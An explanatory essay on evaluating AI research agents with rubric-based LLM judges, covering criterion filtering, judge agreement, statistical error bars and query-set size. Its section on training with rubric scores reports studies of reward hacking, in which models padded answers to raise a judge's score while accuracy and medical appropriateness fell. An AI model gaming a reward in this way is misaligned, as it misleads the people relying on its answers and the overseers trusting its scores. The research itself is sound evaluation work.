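An evaluator could drop the criteria that judges disagree about. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 104 real queries to a financial research service. Language models wrote 14,450 candidate criteria from the reports of ten systems. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then judged every report, and a criterion was kept only if all three agreed on all ten reports for its query. That left 3,687 criteria. A second filter removed those that didn't distinguish between the systems, leaving 2,600, or 18% of the original pool.

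To check the first filter, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each judged 4,052 combinations of report and criterion.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
| Models split | 245 | 371 | 616 |

When the models and the analysts were each unanimous, the two panels gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. The analysts split in 60.2% of cases where the models split, and in 17% of cases where the models were unanimous. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a criterion may be contested or badly worded.

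But all three analysts agreed in the other 39.8% of cases where the models split, so dropping these criteria removes requirements that are clear to experts and difficult only for models. The filter also misses most human disagreement, since the models were unanimous in 569 of the 940 cases where the analysts disagreed.

The rule is also very strict, because one borderline report can eliminate a criterion that works well on the other nine. The models were unanimous on 85% of single verdicts in the sample. If each report independently had an 85% chance of a unanimous verdict, only about 19% of criteria would pass on all ten. Adding more systems to the test would eliminate still more criteria.

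If judges agree less about argument than about content, the filter will tend to remove the criteria that test argument. For the council, "gives the annual running cost" would probably survive, while "weighs the burden on low-income drivers against the health benefits" might not. The score would become more reliable but a less valid measure of the whole report. Evaluators could instead send a sample of the disputed criteria to experts, keep those the experts find clear, and report the contested ones separately.

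The second filter removed 1,056 criteria that every system met, so a report gets no credit for essentials that all ten systems include. Kimi's score fell from 70.0% to 58.6% and Perplexity's from 44.3% to 22.2%. The order of the systems stayed the same, but the lower percentages don't measure how complete the reports are. The criteria also came from the systems' own reports, so anything all ten overlooked was unlikely to become a criterion.

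### The case for LLM judges

Cost is the most obvious reason to use LLM judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all three agents' ResearcherBench reports for about $112, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them for $18. For RuVerBench, two groups of people each labelled all 2,458 cases, which took about 500 hours in total. At that pace, one group would need roughly 280 hours for ResearcherBench's 2,793 verdicts, although RuVerBench's coding cases are longer than research reports. Without LLM judges, most teams would have to use fewer queries or vaguer scores.

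LLM judges are also consistent. When Luan and colleagues ran one judge three times on the same reports, with all of a query's criteria in a single prompt, it gave the same verdict all three times for 91% of the criteria. Any team can use the same model and prompt, whereas a new panel of experts may bring different standards.

However, a judge can make the same error on every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of responses. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat-run reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured one position in the pair. A judge that checks one criterion at a time has no pair order to favour, but it could be consistently lenient, and repeat runs wouldn't reveal that.

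The best argument for LLM judges is that they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In Luan and colleagues' test, the average kappa was 0.69 between a model and an analyst and 0.62 between two analysts. RACE's human study had a similar result. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. Because experts are themselves an imperfect standard, replacing a single expert with a good model may reduce accuracy only slightly. But a model can match experts on average and still do worse on the contested criteria, where expert judgement is most valuable.

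Judges' completeness scores also depend on whether a report contains the relevant passages. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered one question, completeness on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under the other. Scores barely changed on questions whose passages were left intact.

As with RACE and DRACO, changing the judge usually affects the scores more than the ranking. Wang and colleagues' two judges gave scores that differed by 8 points on average, but their rankings of ten agents had a tau of 0.87. None of the 28 pairs of agents more than two points apart under the first judge changed places under the second. On ResearcherBench, however, OpenAI led Google by one point under o3-mini but trailed it by 7.3 points under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

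## Training on rubric scores: when coverage rises and quality falls

Developers also use rubric scores to train language models, which lets us test whether the scores are valid. If a coverage score measures quality, a model trained to raise it should write better answers. This test is harder to pass than a comparison of a judge's verdicts with an expert's on existing reports, because training favours anything that raises the score, including tricks that ordinary reports don't contain. A score that fails this test may still rank ordinary reports well, but we should trust it less for a model that has learned to maximise it.

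Models are usually trained on rubric scores with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and an LLM judge scores each against the prompt's rubric. These scores are the rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write answers like the rest. A typical run repeats this for hundreds of steps.

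### Higher scores and worse medical advice

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria. They tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and calculated two scores. The coverage score uses criteria specific to each conversation, much like the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. These check whether the answer gets the decision right for the person, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

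Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in a wordy answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both coverage and appropriateness, so the difference comes from the criteria.

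The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. When ties are included, those shares fall to 45% and 76%. The researchers had told the judges to consider unnecessary length, which put the trained model at a disadvantage.

All these judges are language models, and the size of the drop depends on which one does the scoring. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more reliable, since its agreement with physicians was almost as high as their agreement with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1).

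### Why adding up points rewards padding

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so a criterion earns the same points however hard it is to meet. For example, a rubric might give the same weight to mentioning one more symptom as to correctly deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance, which is harder. The model can then make up for a wrong decision by mentioning another symptom.

To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference, because no criterion forbade it.

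Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric for the council's report has ten criteria worth one point each.

| Group of criteria | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, running costs, low-income drivers, and a recommendation that follows from them (4) | 4 met | 3 met, no recommendation |
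| Air quality, noise and road injuries (3) | 3 met | 3 met |
| Parking, deliveries and exemptions (3) | 0 met | 3 met |
| Score if points are added up | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Score if only complete groups count | 7/10 | 6/10 |

Draft 2 wins when points are added up, even though it never answers the council's question. Counting only complete groups reverses the order.

The researchers trained the medical model again with several alternative rewards.

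| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with conditions for failing it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so cutting length alone doesn't solve the problem. Grouping the same criteria recovered about 9 of the 28 lost points, which is good evidence that adding up points causes part of the loss.

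The researchers attribute the remaining loss to points still adding up across groups, but that can't be the only cause. When they merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing verdict, leaving no points to add, appropriateness was still only 36.9 and answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Some of the loss must come from the judge or the content of the criteria.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

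Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much more accurate one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the results.

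The training judge's error rate at each stage was the share of its newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement.

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. A panel of three models compared medical answers from before and after this training. The panel chose the trained model's answers on about 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on about 80% when it didn't. The same panel made both comparisons, so judge quality can't explain the reversal.

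On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% went to checks for errors or unwanted material. On HealthBench, where such checks carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.2 points instead of 1.0. This fits their explanation that the weighting contributed to the decline, but doesn't prove it, since the two sets of prompts differ in other ways and each training setting had only one run.

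This suggests that plain lists of expected content would be risky training targets for research reports. TREC's nuggets and DRBench Pro's criteria reward only what a report contains. ResearchRubrics and DRACO also subtract points for faults, so they should be safer, as long as their penalties cover the faults that training encourages.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent a model from relying on the same easy criteria at every step. At each training step, the method ignores a new random selection of each rubric's criteria, typically 30% to 50% of them. It scores all answers to a prompt in the same step on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

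They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. HealthBench-Hard contains difficult medical conversations, and ResearchQA contains academic questions that Yifei and colleagues derived from survey articles.

| Benchmark and training method | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
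| HealthBench-Hard, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The late 7-point gain on ResearchQA is fairly convincing, because dropout also helped there at both dropout rates and all three model sizes. The 2-point gain on HealthBench-Hard could easily be chance. Two runs of a smaller model with the same dropout setting scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while ordinary training scored 23.2%.

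Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score with dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of the comparison, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping at the right time matters more, since ordinary training at its peak scored about 10 points higher than dropout did late in training. A developer needs a second measure of quality to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues could afford to use Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

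### Research agents that improved

Rubric training has also raised the scores of agents that search the web and write reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, collect evidence on a topic, then write both a query and a rubric from it, so that the rubric checks what the query requires. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on about 9,000 such pairs. Its average score on three benchmarks, including ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, rose from 60.8 to 68.3. They report a similar rise, from 59.9 to 68.2, for *DR Tulu*, an agent whose rubrics changed during training in response to its own reports.

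The rubric score made up only half of Zhu and colleagues' reward. The rest came from citation quality, format and use of search tools, so the results can't be attributed to the rubric alone. But the choice of rubric did matter. When they kept the queries and the rest of the reward the same but had a model write rubrics from the query and search results, the average after 75 training steps was 63.3 instead of 67.1.

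Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from human judgements instead in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a model to write rubrics that give the preferred report a higher score. Training an agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch with those rubrics as the reward raised its score on DeepResearch Bench from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with only 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics.

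This reward is also a weighted sum, so a summed reward doesn't always make reports visibly worse. The judge scored each criterion from 1 to 10, which may give less credit for a bare mention than a yes/no verdict does. Readability also rose from 44.5 to 50.8, which is some evidence against heavy padding.

These results are encouraging, but the benchmarks use LLM judges with rubrics or a reference report, so an agent that has learned to satisfy such judges could score well without writing better reports. Even RACE's readability score comes from the same judge as its other scores.

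### From medicine to research reports

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers three other fields, each with its own trained model. The science model answered academic questions from ResearchQA, the closest to what people ask a deep research agent. The table shows the results from judges who compared answers without a rubric. Appropriateness here is based on four general criteria, such as whether an answer avoids repetition and needless material.

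| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: wins for untrained / trained | GPT-5.6-luna: wins for untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 136 / 71 | 229 / 16 |
| Science | −11.2 | 3 / 262 | 151 / 15 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 45 / 138 | 81 / 99 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0 / 292 | 4 / 266 |

In science, the judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's coverage on ResearchQA had risen from 51.8 to 62.9, but almost none of the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed the check for repetition and needless material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts evidently favored the extra content despite the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna's didn't. People could reasonably disagree too, because a parent with a feverish baby needs one clear instruction, while someone starting a literature review may want every method listed, including the obscure ones. The grouped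 rubrics that helped in medicine slightly lowered coverage on ResearchQA, partly because the model left out niche cases.

The incentive to pad probably carries over to web research reports, since most of their rubrics also add up points for content. The size of the harm in medicine doesn't carry over, because readers of research reports usually want more breadth than patients do, and an agent that has to search and cite may make fewer false claims as its reports get longer. The medical experiments also used small models that answered without searching.

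If a developer trained an agent on rubrics resembling the benchmark's, a high coverage score is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the same score from an agent that never trained on such rubrics. The developer could provide better evidence by showing people reports from before and after training, without the rubric, and asking which they would rather use. For the council, that would mean checking whether officers could find the recommendation and whether the evidence supported it.

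## Twenty queries or a hundred: how much a small query set can show

Reading reports from before and after every change takes time, so developers test on as few queries as they can. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes testing the agent behind Claude's research feature on about 20 queries that represented real use. One LLM judge graded each report on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools, giving scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. Anthropic also tried using several judges to score the different qualities, but found that a single prompt gave scores that were the most consistent and closest to people's judgments.

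Anthropic argues that so few queries can be enough because early changes tend to have large effects. A better prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and a team can see that without hundreds of queries. Teams that wait until they can build a large test set go without feedback in the months when it would help most.

### What twenty queries can detect

On 20 queries, a rise from 30% to 80% means 16 passes instead of 6. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, p, that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if the two versions were equally good. Here p is about 0.004, so Anthropic is right about changes of this size. But if passes rise from 12 to 14, p is 0.74, and the team learns very little about whether the new version is better.

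The smallest statistically significant improvement is closer to the first case than to the second. If the old version passes 6 of 20 queries, 13 passes for the new version just miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056) and 14 meet it (p = 0.026), so the success rate has to rise by 40 percentage points. A team would need roughly 350 queries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 70%.

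Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If both versions answered the same 20 queries, the team can use a paired test, which looks only at the queries whose result changed. If ten queries went from fail to pass and none went the other way, p is 0.002, slightly lower than before. But for a rise from 12 passes to 14, the lowest possible p is 0.5. The smallest change that brings p below 0.05 is six queries all changing in the same direction, so with 20 queries even a paired test can't detect an improvement of less than 30 percentage points.

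Trying many changes on the same small query set also risks mistaking luck for improvement. If a team tests ten prompts that all have a true success rate of 60%, and luck affects each one independently, the best of them will pass about 76% of 20 queries on average. The team would see a 16-point gain that doesn't exist. Testing the winner on fresh queries would expose the mistake.

Twenty reports are more useful for finding faults than for measuring small improvements. If a fault affects one report in five, someone who reads 20 reports has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. By reading reports, Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the agent chose websites written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. A fault that affects one report in 50 has only a 33% chance of appearing in 20 reports.

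Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, but says mature agents may need larger and harder sets because the effects are smaller. Leading research agents are already at that stage. Many differ by only one or two points on public leaderboards, and 20 queries are far too few to detect a difference that small.

### Error bars

Coverage scores carry more information than a pass or fail, so they need fewer queries. To compare two agents, an evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each query and averages the differences. The 95% interval around that average is:

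average difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences / √number of queries)

The standard deviation is the typical distance between one query's difference and the average difference. The multiplier t falls from 2.09 with 20 queries to 1.98 with 100. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the interval is about 7 points either way with 20 queries and 3 with 100. The second column of intervals is for a standard deviation of 25 points.

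| Queries | Standard deviation of 15 | Standard deviation of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±7.0 | ±11.7 |
| 50 | ±4.3 | ±7.1 |
| 100 | ±3.0 | ±5.0 |
| 150 | ±2.4 | ±4.0 |

A standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. When two judges regraded ResearcherBench, the confidence intervals for Google's lead over OpenAI implied standard deviations of about 19 and 25 points. RACE scores vary less, but the gaps between agents are also smaller.

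The error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many queries. A benchmark that grew from 100 queries to 400 could detect differences about half as large. But each ResearchRubrics prompt took 28 hours of work, and at that rate the extra 300 queries would take 8,400 hours.

The usual formula also understates the error in small sets. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with a known success rate. With 100 pass/fail questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with smaller sets they did so less often.

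The formula fails most clearly near 0% and 100%. For a set of 20 queries, the table compares it with the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

| Passes | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

An agent that passes all 20 queries could easily fail ten of the next hundred, but the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero.

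Their other main recommendation is a Bayesian interval. In its simplest form, it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. The same method gives the probability that one version is better than another. For 12 passes against 14, treated as unpaired, the second version has about a 74% chance of being better. The match with the p-value of 0.74 is a coincidence. A developer choosing between two prompts that cost the same might reasonably pick the second on those odds, but shouldn't announce an improvement. Bowyer and colleagues also found Fisher's test too cautious in small sets, another reason to prefer the Bayesian comparison.

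Bowyer and colleagues advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the existing results and measures how much the average varies, because it gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches the same conclusion from simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software prints no statistics for sets of fewer than 15 items. It also covers rubric scores and other data that aren't pass/fail. Most of Bowyer and colleagues' tests used pass/fail results, so their exact error rates may not apply to coverage scores, which rarely reach 0% or 100%.

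### Many criteria, few queries

ResearchRubrics has 2,593 criteria, but its effective sample is smaller because the criteria belong to only 101 queries, and results on criteria for the same query tend to be correlated. For example, an agent that misreads the congestion charge query as a question about parking will fail most of that query's criteria.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

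design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of criteria per query and ρ is the correlation between criteria for the same query. ResearchRubrics averages 25.7 criteria per query. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24.7 × 0.2, or 5.9, and the 2,593 criteria carry as much information as about 437 independent ones. For an agent that meets 60% of the criteria, the 95% interval is about ±4.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.9 if all the criteria were independent.

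After that, adding criteria to the same queries helps very little. With ρ at 0.2, the effective number cannot exceed five times the number of queries, however many criteria the evaluator writes. The table applies the same assumption to four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Queries | Criteria | Effective number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 437 |
| DRACO | 100 | about 3,930 | 454 |
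| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | 625 |
| DRBench Pro | 144 | 44,102 | 711 |

DRBench Pro has 17 times as many criteria as ResearchRubrics but only 1.6 times as much information for estimating an agent's average score. The extra criteria may still make each report's score more complete.

The true correlation could be quite different from 0.2. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation between test problems that shared a source and found about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository and 0.74 for school maths problems made from the same template. Those values would give ResearchRubrics an effective number of roughly 1,400 and 135, respectively.

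Clustering made scores on the maths problems much less stable. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of scores between draws was 2.7 points. It rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives a more direct example for checklists like those in research benchmarks. The judge made 85 mistakes in 1,800 verdicts, an error rate of 4.7%. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.7% to 5.7%. But the mistakes cluster by question, so the published interval treats each of the 13 questions as one unit and runs from 2.6% to 6.9%.

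An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by giving each report one score and calculating the error bar from the 101 scores. The criteria for one query then count as one observation, as the formula in the previous section requires.

Queries can form clusters too. DRBench Pro's 144 cases came from 48 starting pages, three cases to a page, so an agent that knows a lot about the Cunard Line may do well on all three cases from that page. If this effect is strong, an error bar that treats the 144 cases as independent would be too narrow. Resampling whole starting pages instead of individual cases would account for the clustering.

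### What more queries can't fix

So far, the error bars cover only the uncertainty from which queries the evaluator chose. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) adds the judge as a source of error. A judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't affect the ranking, but a judge can also favour one system, and scoring more queries with the same judge won't remove that preference.

Anand splits the error in comparing systems into four parts:

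error variance = A/q + B/j + C/(q × j) + D/(q × j × r)

Here q is the number of queries, j the number of judges and r the number of times each judge repeats a verdict. The other letters stand for variances:

- A: some systems do better on some queries
- B: some judges favour some systems
- C: a judge may favour a system on one particular query
- D: a judge may give a different verdict when asked again

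The smallest detectable difference between two systems follows from the total:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Every part except B/j has q in the denominator and so shrinks towards zero as queries are added. B/j shrinks only when judges are added.

Suppose A is 75, B is 4, and C and D add up to 37.5. With one judge and one run, these values give the standard deviation of 15 points from the first example. B is new here, and a value of 4 means that a judge's preferences typically move a system's score by 2 points relative to the others.

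| | 20 queries | 100 queries | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 8.6 points | 6.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Three judges | 6.6 points | 4.1 points | 3.2 points |

Three judges on 100 queries can detect a smaller difference than one judge on any number of queries. The earlier 3-point error bar for 100 queries left out the choice of judge, and including it raises the error bar to 6.3 points. Even these values are slightly too small for reliable detection, since an evaluation would miss a true difference of exactly the stated size about half the time.

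Uncertainty from the choice of judge matters only if the claim is about quality in general. More queries can settle whether one agent scores higher than another with GPT-5.5, DeepResearch Bench's official judge. But readers usually want to know which agent writes better reports, and another good judge might disagree with GPT-5.5 about that.

### How large the limits are

Anand measured these variances with about 350,000 verdicts on answers to chat questions. Nine LLM judges gave every answer one overall score from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). With one judge and each benchmark's full number of questions, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, or 8% to 25% of the scale. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons, converted to the same scale, was 0.28 points.

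Adding questions can do little to reduce the smallest detectable difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, going from 30 questions to all 805 lowered it only from 0.58 to 0.41. If the choice of questions had been the only source of error, it would have fallen to about 0.11.

Anand also calculates reliability, which is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum. With only one judge, adding questions can raise reliability only up to a ceiling, which depends on how much judges' preferences differ.

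| Question set | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Questions chosen to separate the systems | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Anand regards the six current judges as the fairer choice. With them, three of the four sets exceed 0.8, and MT-Bench reaches 0.798. The range of 0.41 to 1.24 points comes from all nine judges, so a team using only current models could probably detect somewhat smaller differences.

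Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. When Anand kept only the ten leading models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets. Similar systems are harder to rank even if the judges are no worse. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows a related problem with a common measure of consistency between checklist items. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. An evaluator who reports a reliability figure therefore has to say which systems and judges it covers.

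These numbers don't transfer directly to research reports, because chat answers are short and a single mark out of five leaves more to a judge's taste than a list of narrow criteria does. Anand found that, on the same MT-Bench questions, using the benchmark's own prompt, ten-point scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Good criteria might do the same for reports. But the formula applies to any score a judge gives, and the two judges on ResearcherBench favoured different agents to different degrees.

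Adding judges won't remove a preference that they all share. Arawjo's remedy is to have people score a subset of the outputs, estimate the judge's bias from those scores, and correct the results for the full set. Checking that the judge agrees with people isn't enough. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

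### Asking which report is better

Anand then had judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring one at a time. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with the same baseline model, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. The ceiling rose to 0.986, and a single judge reached a reliability of 0.93. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it is better than another answer. Incomplete data left 11 systems in the main calculation, so the ceiling could be as low as 0.93, which is still higher than any ceiling in the one-at-a-time tests.

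Pairwise comparison introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7 points, so a team that always put its new version first could report a typical improvement even if the new version were no better. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

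Pairwise judging removes most of the disagreement between judges, but results from small query sets remain imprecise even when each pair is judged in both orders. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19 percentage points, and with 500 questions it was still 10.

### Running the agent again

An agent's report also changes from run to run. Google's agent wrote ten very different reports on one query. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found similar variation on a larger scale. He sent the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The engines cited different sources each time, although the pages had hardly changed. In one sample of 200 responses about running gear, tomsguide.com received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's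 citations and runnersworld.com 6%, but the uncertainty interval for tomsguide.com ran from 5.5% to 12.5%.

These were short answers, not research reports, and a change of sources doesn't necessarily change the score, because two pages can support the same fact. But an audit of one run's citations covers only one of many possible sets of sources.

Suppose an evaluator can collect 100 reports from each of two agents, either by running 100 queries once or 20 queries five times. In the example with a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance is 225. Suppose 125 of that comes from differences between queries and 100 from variation between runs. The first plan then gives an interval of 3.0 points either way, and the second gives 5.6. Adding queries averages out both kinds of variation, while repeating runs averages out only the variation between runs. With 20 queries, going from one run each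 to unlimited runs would narrow the interval only from 7.0 points to 5.2.

Repeated runs make more sense when good queries are hard to write. Another run often costs a few dollars or less, while a new ResearchRubrics prompt takes days of work. Repeated runs also show how consistent the agent is, which matters to someone who will use it only once. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% chance of success on a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the agent leaves low-income drivers out of one congestion charge report in four, its average coverage score may still look good, but the council can't tell whether its own report is one of those that omit them.

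In Anand's audit of 227 papers that compared systems with an LLM judge, only about 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. Researchers who do repeat one should check that the judge produces a new response each time. In Anand's own study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned the stored earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

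### One field at a time

Many benchmarks also publish scores by field, and readers look up their own. DeepResearch Bench has four or five queries in each of its 22 fields. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for a difference between two agents is about 19 points either way with five queries and 24 with four. Splitting the results by language as well leaves two queries, which makes the interval wider than the whole scale.

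Testing many fields separately makes false findings likely. If two agents were equally good in every field and an evaluator tested each of 22 fields at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 68%. A claim that one agent is better at finance or law therefore needs more evidence than a gap in a table of scores by field. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing each part of a benchmark separately because questions from different parts aren't interchangeable, but this leaves very little data for each part.

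A lead across many fields is more convincing than a lead in one. Claude Opus 5 led in 23 of the 24 subject areas in DRBench Pro. Each area had only six cases, so hardly any of those leads would mean much alone, but together they are good evidence that Claude was ahead on that benchmark overall. Evaluators who want to compare fields could merge them into four or five broad groups of at least 20 queries each, or write more queries for the few fields they care about.

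### Do the queries represent real use?

An error bar describes how far the score might move if the evaluator drew another set of queries in the same way. It doesn't account for differences between those queries and what people actually ask. The expert-written tasks in DeepResearch Bench and the previously unsuccessful requests in DRACO are useful for telling strong agents apart, but scores on them probably underestimate how well an agent handles ordinary requests.

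One of Anthropic's two posts recommends testing on queries that represent normal use, which estimates how well the agent serves its users. The other recommends testing on tasks drawn from past failures, which shows whether a team has fixed known problems. A team that tested only on past failures could see its score rise from 20% to 80% while most users noticed no change.

Real use is also very varied. The five largest categories that Anthropic reported for its research feature, such as developing software systems and planning business growth, made up only 38% of use. A kind of request that makes up 5% of use has a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20 queries, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the evaluator samples from real requests, a larger set therefore covers more kinds of use as well as narrowing the error bars.

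A larger query set won't correct unbalanced sampling. Qiu tested the effect of such sampling using programming tasks from 12 code repositories of very different sizes. Choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. DRBench Pro similarly gives each of its 24 subject areas six cases, whether or not people ask about them equally often. An evaluator with usage data could weight each area's score by its share of real requests, but an area with only a few queries would then add its large error to the total.

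Choosing queries for their power to separate agents has a similar drawback. Anand recommends this approach, and with current judges the resulting set had the highest ceiling of the four. But the queries that every agent answers well may be the ones most users ask. Dropping them makes it easier to rank the agents but exaggerates how much the choice of agent matters to those users.
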